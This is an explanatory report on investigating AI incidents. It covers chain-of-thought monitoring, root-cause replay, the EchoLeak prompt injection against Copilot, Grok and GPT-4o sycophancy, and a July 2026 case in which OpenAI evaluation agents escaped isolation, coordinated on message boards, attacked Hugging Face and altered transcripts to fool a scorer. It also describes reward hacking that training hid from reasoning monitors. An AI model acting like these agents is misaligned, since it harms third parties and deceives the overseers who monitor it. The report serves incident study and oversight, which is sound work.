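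The causes may be difficult to avoid. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied models' abilities to solve problems without written reasoning and to control what their reasoning contains. Models with lower pretraining loss or certain design changes were better at the first. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 probably made its models harder to monitor as well as more capable.

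Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies. A model that can hide its reasoning won't necessarily do so. But reasoning that shows no sign of deception is weaker evidence of honesty from a model with these abilities than from one that couldn't hide anything.

Developers can also damage this evidence by mistake. Google DeepMind discovered that a training penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as to its behaviour. To estimate the effect, it analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

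| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. If the model made 1,000 hacks early in training and hacks then increased by 26%, in line with the signs in its solutions, unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459 (0.364 × 1,260). In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to mention them less.

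This problem may arise even if a developer never deliberately scores the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other possible causes, including that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer. Training that rewards certain answers may therefore also change the written reasoning. The paper adds another cause, a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants.

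A chain of thought that openly discusses an action may still be a poor explanation of it. Mythos 5, for example, gave invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. An auditor can't tell from the text alone whether these were a sincere error or an excuse for something the model was going to do anyway.

AISI still considers monitoring valuable, particularly when a harmful action is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to plan. Jordan Taylor, who also worked on the sandbagging exercise, described current oversight as "not great, not terrible" in a personal comment on AISI's May 2026 report on the loss of oversight. Taylor thought people could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad, either by reading its reasoning or because it admitted what it had done.

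Outsiders who want to rely on the chain of thought need information that only the developer has. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes five conditions that must hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, and an indicator for each that developers should publish. The conditions form a chain, so if several indicators get worse at once, the earliest condition to fail is where monitoring first broke down. An auditor should also ask whether any part of training scored the model's reasoning, even by accident, because the reasoning may then look clean only because training rewarded it for looking that way.

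## Finding the cause of an incident from logs

An agent's written reasoning can give warning of an incident or help explain one afterwards. Investigators look for root causes, which are factors that someone could have changed and without which the incident would not have happened. Most incidents have several, and finding them takes more than reading the log.

### The procedure

An investigation has five steps:

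1. Fix the timeline, using records from every system involved.
2. Recover what the AI system saw before each important action.
3. List the candidate causes.
4. Replay the run with one thing changed, once for each candidate.
5. Name what could have been different, and who could have changed it.

Suppose a company's accounting agent pays a $9,000 invoice twice. The bank's records show payments at 10:02:05 and 10:02:50. In the agent's transcript, the payment software reports at 10:02:35 that the first payment failed, although the software had only stopped waiting for the bank's reply. The investigator needs the bank's records to discover the double payment, and the transcript to see that the agent had a reason to pay again.

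Three things might have caused the second payment: the misleading error message, the company's instruction to pay every invoice that day, or the agent's failure to check the account before it tried again. To test the first two, the investigator restores the run to the moment of the error and lets the agent continue, 50 times for each version.

| Version | Replays with a second payment |
|---|---|
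| Nothing changed | 40 of 50 |
| Error message changed to "payment status unknown" | 5 of 50 |
| Instruction to pay the same day removed | 38 of 50 |

A model's output varies from run to run, so the unchanged replays are needed for comparison. The error message made a large difference, but the gap between 40 and 38 could easily be chance. The software's supplier could have written an accurate message. The company could also have blocked duplicate payments, which would have prevented the remaining five cases too.

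Replaying a run from just before the error takes much less work than replaying all of it. If the agent makes the error in only one complete run in 1,000, then 100 complete replays have a 90% chance of never reproducing it (0.999¹⁰⁰). But replays that start late can't test causes from earlier in the run.

If either of two faults would be enough to cause an incident, the incident will still happen in a replay that fixes only one, so the investigator has to try fixing both. Replays are also limited because the log contains a tool's replies only to requests the agent made. If the replayed agent makes a new request, the investigator needs a working copy of the tool or a good simulation of it. AISI built simulations of this kind to study Mythos 5 after its own incident in July 2026.

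### Three kinds of cause

Investigators can easily overlook a candidate cause, so a checklist helps. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted one from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from an individual's error to the conditions and decisions behind it. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and methods, the scaffolding, and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model.
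- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use: the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four cognitive errors with an agent that adds payments to a website. It might overlook code that already exists, or fail to realise that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly. It might build its own form for card details when a safer one is available, or leave out the code that handles errors. These labels describe visible behaviour and don't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

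An agent's cognitive errors come last in the chain of causes and result from system and contextual factors. An investigator who concludes only that "the agent misread the email" has therefore stopped too early, because somebody could have filtered the email, limited the agent's access to private files or trained the model differently.

Ezell and colleagues also set out which records bear on each kind of cause:

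| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts and outside information, such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Logs of the scaffolding | Yes | No | No |
| The model's reasoning, answers and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documents and change logs | Yes | No | No |
| Tool versions, permissions, errors and stored data | No | Yes | No |

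The last column seems too strict. An investigator can't tell whether an agent overlooked an error message without a record showing that the message was in the information the agent received.

To replay an incident, the investigator also needs access to the same model version with the same settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the outputs vary. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact version and any settings that aren't sensitive. Developers would keep the full logs and a record of each change to the system, and show them to investigators on request. Privacy concerns and storage costs limit how long developers can keep these records.

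Some evidence lies outside the agent's log. If an agent uses a web browser, a log of screenshots may not show that the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. The state of a tool before and after the agent used it also matters, such as the contents of a shopping basket. Websites change, so Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to archived copies from the time of the incident.

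Public incident databases rarely contain any of this, because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A database could label both with the same type of accident, harm and technical cause, although an engineer would need to fix different things.

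### What public information left open about EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user clicking on anything. Hiding instructions in material the model reads is called indirect prompt injection. Researchers reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it.

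Ezell and colleagues tried to identify the causes from public information:

| Kind of cause | What the public could establish | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding let harmful instructions in and confidential data out | How its defences worked and why they failed |
| Contextual | An attacker could place instructions in an inbox that Copilot could read | Which wordings would succeed |
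| Cognitive | Copilot followed the instructions | Whether it mistook them for the user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway |

The remedy depends on whether Copilot mistook the email for a request or recognised the attack and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might help in the first case but would probably do much less in the second. The output could be identical in both cases, so an investigator would need the model's reasoning to tell them apart, and even that might not be a faithful account.

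Outsiders also couldn't judge how complete Microsoft's repair was. A filter might block the researchers' email but miss the same attack worded differently. Ezell and colleagues would want logs of the attack, the model's reasoning, and documents on Copilot's defences before and after the repair.

### When a record of changes is enough

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed the problem but could not determine its cause because they could not see the system prompt. xAI explained that someone had changed the prompt to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

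In the Grok incident, a record of changes to the system prompt was more useful than thousands of conversations would have been, because the odd answers had one thing in common and a recent change to Grok's instructions closely matched it. EchoLeak involved no such change, since an attacker exploited the way Copilot normally worked.

An investigator can tell from the prompt record why Grok behaved as it did, but to establish responsibility they would also need to know who changed the prompt and who was supposed to check the change. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the company's review process.

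A change log is less helpful when a developer changes several things at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then became excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but the cause was not obvious even to the company. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to test versions with different combinations of the changes, and five changes have 32 possible combinations (2⁵).

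### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident in July 2026 tested how much investigators can learn from logs. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on several of its models. The agents were supposed to work alone and without open internet access, but many found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

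*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

The two companies connected their records on July 20. OpenAI was following up a security alert from the previous day when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

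That first disclosure left many questions open. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes one about the agent: "How did it rationalize its behavior?" Hugging Face's records could show what an intruder did to its servers, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited METR to examine the transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free use of its models for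 the analysis.

The findings depended heavily on which transcripts OpenAI provided:

| Visit | Records | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more, with the full set of messages arriving late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with more time | The main types of message, but not how sophisticated the cooperation was |
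| August 15–16 | Nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | The order of events and how the large joint projects developed |

OpenAI chose the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check what was missing, METR took a random sample of 100 messages. Of the 15 that concerned the attack, only three came from agents whose transcripts METR had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and provided the transcripts of agents that had used the main message board.

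METR then repeated its check and this time found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One message in the sample of 100 had no identified author, so the true share of missing activity could be as high as about 5% (95% confidence). Parts of many transcripts were also missing, so METR estimated that it had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity.

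The investigators also had to reconstruct the timeline, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They looked for moments when an agent received the time, for example in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. If an agent's 100th step was at 10:00 and its 200th at 10:50, they would place the 150th at 10:25. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The method is least reliable in long gaps between known times.

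### What the logs could answer

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. METR called its answers preliminary:

| Question | Answer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | A few agents may have run on other models |
| What were their instructions? | To solve a hacking task by using one specified flaw | Agents may have taken other agents' messages as instructions |
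| What happened, and in what order? | A detailed account of July 8 to 13 | Why many agents stopped at the same moment on July 12 |
| How did they reason? | Most wanted information about the program that would score them | METR had little time to check its AI readers' labels |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Some altered parts of their transcripts, apparently to fool the scoring program | Subtler alterations may have escaped notice |
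| Did they work together? | About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Some messages went through other channels |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat | METR could not rerun the test with the main model |

The transcripts were most useful as evidence of the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found many similar statements and no case of an agent concluding that the attack was part of its task. A few agents refused to take part. An honest misunderstanding of the task is therefore unlikely to explain most of the attack.

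The transcripts also changed the account of the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR had AI readers label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The readers found that 97 agents showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. They judged the main motive to be the scoring program for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30.

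Many agents had already worked out the correct answer by a forbidden method. They concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

### What they could not answer

OpenAI set the inquiry to cover June 26 to July 13. It chose the first date because an agent gained administrator access to an internal service that day, and the last because it was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. But OpenAI's agents had used improvised message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until July 19. METR therefore could not trace how the behaviour began or examine what the agents did after they lost access to Hugging Face.

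The investigation also did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators did not judge OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies.

They could not read all the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had been one million tokens long, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all.

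METR relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs. These AI readers made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Their summaries were also sometimes too favorable to the agents. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

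GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it deliberately misled the investigators. The investigators found no case of it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Having a model from another developer read a sample of the same transcripts would be a sensible precaution, although that model could make some of the same mistakes.

METR also had no access to the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from replaying a run with one thing changed. Although they could describe in great detail what the agents did before the attack, they could not test which of the conditions had been necessary.

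### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI and METR published separate reports on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's at 37 pages and METR's at 91. OpenAI's report covers a longer period, from May until after the attack, and describes the company's response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

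In its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. It also blames missing safeguards. OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions online as a primary driver, whereas METR puts more weight on their search for information about scoring. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since OpenAI also says that agents kept going because of their beliefs about the scorer.

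The four patterns describe what the agents did. To get to root causes, an investigator has to ask what produced those patterns and what OpenAI could have changed. The two reports suggest several candidates:

| Candidate cause | Evidence | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that may have been impossible | 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved | Rerun the test with only tasks that have a known solution |
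| A false belief about scoring | Many agents had the right answer but carried on | Tell the agents how scoring works |
| No production system prompt or scaffolding | With both in place, attacks on infrastructure could fall by a factor of over 100 | Add each one separately |
| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI's current monitor would have raised the alarm over a day before the breach | Run the monitor as it existed before the incident on the stored transcripts |
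| Weak response to earlier warnings | Staff traced an alert on June 27 to an evaluation but let it continue | Examine decisions and interview staff |

The evidence about impossible tasks is strong but indirect. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved, and each of these was about 47 times as likely as a solved task to come up on the board. But agents may have spent longer on hard tasks, which would have given them more time to find the board. A rerun that gave every agent the same amount of time would help separate the effect of extra time from the effect of impossibility itself.

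OpenAI's test with its production system prompt and scaffolding comes closest to a replay. The test changed both at once, so it doesn't show which one made the difference. That may not matter much to a company that will always use both, but an investigator deciding what to require of other developers would need to test them separately.

The claim about monitoring is plausible because OpenAI could run its monitor on existing transcripts. But it had improved its monitoring methods with hindsight, and a monitor adjusted to recognise one incident will find that incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. An internal team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. After the alert on June 27, responders found that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

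Replaying a model cannot explain that decision, so an investigator would have to find out what the staff knew, who had the authority to stop the run and what the company's rules required. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response and is still reviewing its procedures.

OpenAI also reported that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. This suggests a cause in training, but the July transcripts can't establish one.

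### Was the inquiry independent enough?

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) praise the investigators but consider the arrangements for the investigation inadequate. The three investigators had six days, received the fuller data late and relied on a model that had been involved in the incident. OpenAI, which had its own interests at stake, chose the investigators and decided what they could see.

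Most of these criticisms also appear in METR's report. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR had privately given OpenAI more than 100 excerpts, and had to paraphrase some of those it couldn't quote. METR also said it was aware that a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting investigators again. It said this had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

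There are good reasons to trust the main findings. OpenAI let the investigators return twice and gave them much more complete data after they pointed out the gaps. METR explained how it checked the data and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Several findings were also embarrassing for OpenAI. The critics' argument is stronger on the questions nobody outside the company could examine, especially the warnings OpenAI missed and the causes in training.

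OpenAI's technical report is harder for an outsider to check. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes it for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's shorter summary quotes the agents, but only in brief excerpts that the company selected.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued for a fuller investigation into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the real causes. METR expects this to take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first. That seems sensible, since companies that use a model may need the basic facts long before anyone can explain the role of its training.

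### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

Investigators can't always rely on a developer's goodwill. Several laws now require companies to report serious incidents, but fewer require them to keep the logs that investigators would need to find the cause.

| Rules | Logs | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers keep automatic logs for at least six months | 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death, and 2 for the most widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
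| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers document serious incidents, with no fixed period for keeping every run | "Without undue delay", which the EU's voluntary code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 (California) | No general duty to keep logs of runs | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | No general duty to keep logs of runs | 72 hours |

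High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. Under the rules for these systems, until a provider has informed the authorities of an incident, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so companies need to check which date applies to their system.

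The rules for general-purpose models cover the most capable ones, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". The code of practice gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. Ezell and colleagues cite a draft of the code that calls for the chain of events, as far as the developer can reconstruct it, and a root-cause analysis, and the final code kept both requirements. A developer that had deleted its logs could still file a report, but would have little evidence for the analysis.

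California requires much less. The report has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A regulator probably couldn't identify the cause of the incident from this information.

Legal definitions may also exclude some incidents. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify. The law could also exclude it if the models involved took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which could exclude an incident with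 an unreleased model. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so its part in the attack is harder to exempt.

Reporting deadlines that run from discovery also give a developer more time if it isn't watching closely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, but OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until July 20. If a 72-hour deadline had run from July 20, a report on July 23, 12 days after the break-in, would have been on time.

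## Finding out whether training caused a behaviour

An investigator can replay a run to find out which error message or instruction triggered a harmful action. But if a model flatters, lies or cheats in many situations, the cause may lie in its training, which usage logs don't cover. The training data and a history of the changes the developer made to training can help identify the cause. So can training data attribution, a method that estimates how much particular training examples contributed to an output.

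### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Their conversations showed the behaviour clearly but not its cause.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the changes in more detail. The update included candidate improvements to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI often tests many small changes separately, combines them in one model and then tests that model before release.

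During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals for each answer, such as whether it is correct and whether it is safe. One change in the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the main signal but 0.4 higher on user ratings. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and user ratings for 20%, the flattering answer earns 0.16 less overall (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.3), so training discourages flattery. If each counts for half, the flattering answer earns 0.05 more, and training encourages it.

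OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update:

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements did not track sycophancy |
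| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit part of the testing, and OpenAI gave more weight to the good results |

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

In an early assessment a week after the release, OpenAI could say only that each change "may have played a part" in combination with the others. All the changes had reached users in the same model, so nobody could separate their effects by studying conversations with it. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

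Testing each change separately can also miss a combined effect. Suppose the old model flattered users in 5% of its answers. The new reward signal alone might raise this to 7% and the fresher data alone to 6%, while the two together raise it to 25%.

An investigator who asks for a history of training changes should also ask how much weight each reward signal had and which saved versions of the model include each change. OpenAI admitted that it had not said enough about the update in its public release notes.

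### Matching an output to the training data

If the investigator suspects the data, and has the full access that few developers give, the simplest method is to search for the model's words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

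1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. To find them, the tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
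4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their wording matches the user's prompt and the model's answer.

The tool is fast because it uses a sorted index, much as a person can find a word in a dictionary without reading every page. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average. The server had no graphics processors (GPUs) but needed 40 terabytes of disk space.

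When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found web pages in the model's training data with the same words. A user could then check whether the pages were reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating these pages as causes of the output. The model might have written the same sentence without them, because other pages in its training data also covered the Space Needle.

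Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions, and scored it on how high the true source ranked in the results. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a method that compares sets of short fingerprints.

Even a correct match may not explain the part of an output that an investigator would most want to explain, such as the model's decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a model's moral judgements. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision, though we would expect few matches in the decision because it is short.

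Text matching would also have been little help with GPT-4o. A search for a flattering phrase, even if it found thousands of documents, would not reveal a change in how much user ratings counted.

### How influence functions work

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

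I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

- z is a training example, and z′ is the output under investigation.
- θ\* is the list of the model's weights at the end of training.
- L is the model's loss on a text.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss. It has one number for each weight, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. The symbol ᵀ means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
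- H is the Hessian, a table showing how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts an example's gradient into an estimate of how far the example moved the weights.

A positive score means removing the example should make the output less likely. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in loss.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which is its prediction of a number. It trains on 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on each is half the squared error, so it learns their average, 3. To estimate how much the 6 helped it predict 5, we first calculate the gradient for each, which is θ minus the number: −2 for the 5 and −3 for the 6. H is 1, so the score is (−2) × (−3) = 6. Dividing by the three training examples gives 2, the estimated rise in the loss on 5 if the 6 were removed from training.

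We can check this by retraining on 1 and 2 alone. The model now predicts 1.5, and its loss on the 5 rises from 2 to 6.125, an increase of 4.125. The formula predicted the right direction but only about half the increase, because it assumes a small change and we removed a third of the data.

For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, too many to compute and invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways around this:

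| Method | What it does about H |
|---|---|
| GradSim | Leaves H out and compares the gradients directly |
| TrackStar | Estimates H from how the gradients vary together across examples |
| K-FAC | Approximates H layer by layer, using products of smaller tables |

They also compressed the gradients and scored a sample of about five million sentences instead of all the training data. The formula assumes that training continued until the loss reached a minimum, which is rarely true of large models.

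### How accurate the estimates are

To measure a prediction's accuracy, researchers remove some of the data, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) did this in *MAGIC* with Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) repeatedly, each time leaving out a random 1% of that dataset. Two widely used approximations predicted the resulting losses no better than guessing. Their own method, also called MAGIC, computes the data's influence exactly by working backwards through every training step, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses.

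For each output, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, so studying 100 outputs would take the compute of 300 to 500 training runs. The approximations take more compute than MAGIC for a single output, but each additional output adds very little. MAGIC also becomes less accurate when researchers remove more of the training data, such as 20%.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the compute needed by measuring combinations of outputs and estimating the individual influences from those. It outperformed earlier methods given the same amount of compute, but the language model used had only 92 million weights.

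MAGIC's predictions apply to one training run, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples. A new run on identical data could produce a somewhat different model. An investigator may want to know how an example affected the model that caused harm, while a regulator may care more about the example's average effect across models.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the methods that need less computation on pretraining. They trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text without sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the property, they checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores had it.

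The best results ranged from 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" to 30% for sentences with words like "himself". Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly. For facts, no method did better than 35%.

The retrained models also showed that a model may know a fact without training on a sentence that states it. In one test of 3,221 facts, a model trained on Wikipedia got about 660 right. When the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, the retrained model still got about 400 of those 660 right. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the model may have guessed some answers, but an investigator who found a sentence stating the fact could easily have overestimated that sentence's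 effect on the model's answer.

The project took 1,730 GPU hours, including failed runs, for models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. OLMo's training data are about 800 times larger.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant documents and distractors make attribution less accurate. If a model learns to flatter from 50 redundant documents, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each could get a score near zero even though together they caused the behaviour.

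### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Inspecting training data is also difficult because data on one subject can affect a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Matching datasets of good advice did not have this effect, which is strong evidence that the bad advice was responsible. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder for a reviewer to spot, caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong advice.

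Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, investigated which training examples contributed most to the behaviour. They fine-tuned the model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions ten times each and had another AI model judge the answers. They used influence scores to choose examples to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each choice, varying the starting weights and the order of the data.

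| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

The scores were informative, since removing different sets of the same size had opposite effects. But without the most influential fifth of the data, the model still gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time. A random 5% of the dataset, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the whole dataset. Calling any small set of these examples "the cause" would be misleading, because many other sets would have had a similar effect.

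Paulo and colleagues also found that models differed in which examples affected them most. One model's scores helped filter data for another, but not as well as the second model's own scores did. An investigator who can't access a model should therefore be careful about using a similar one instead.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a "teacher" model can pass a preference to a "student" model through data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

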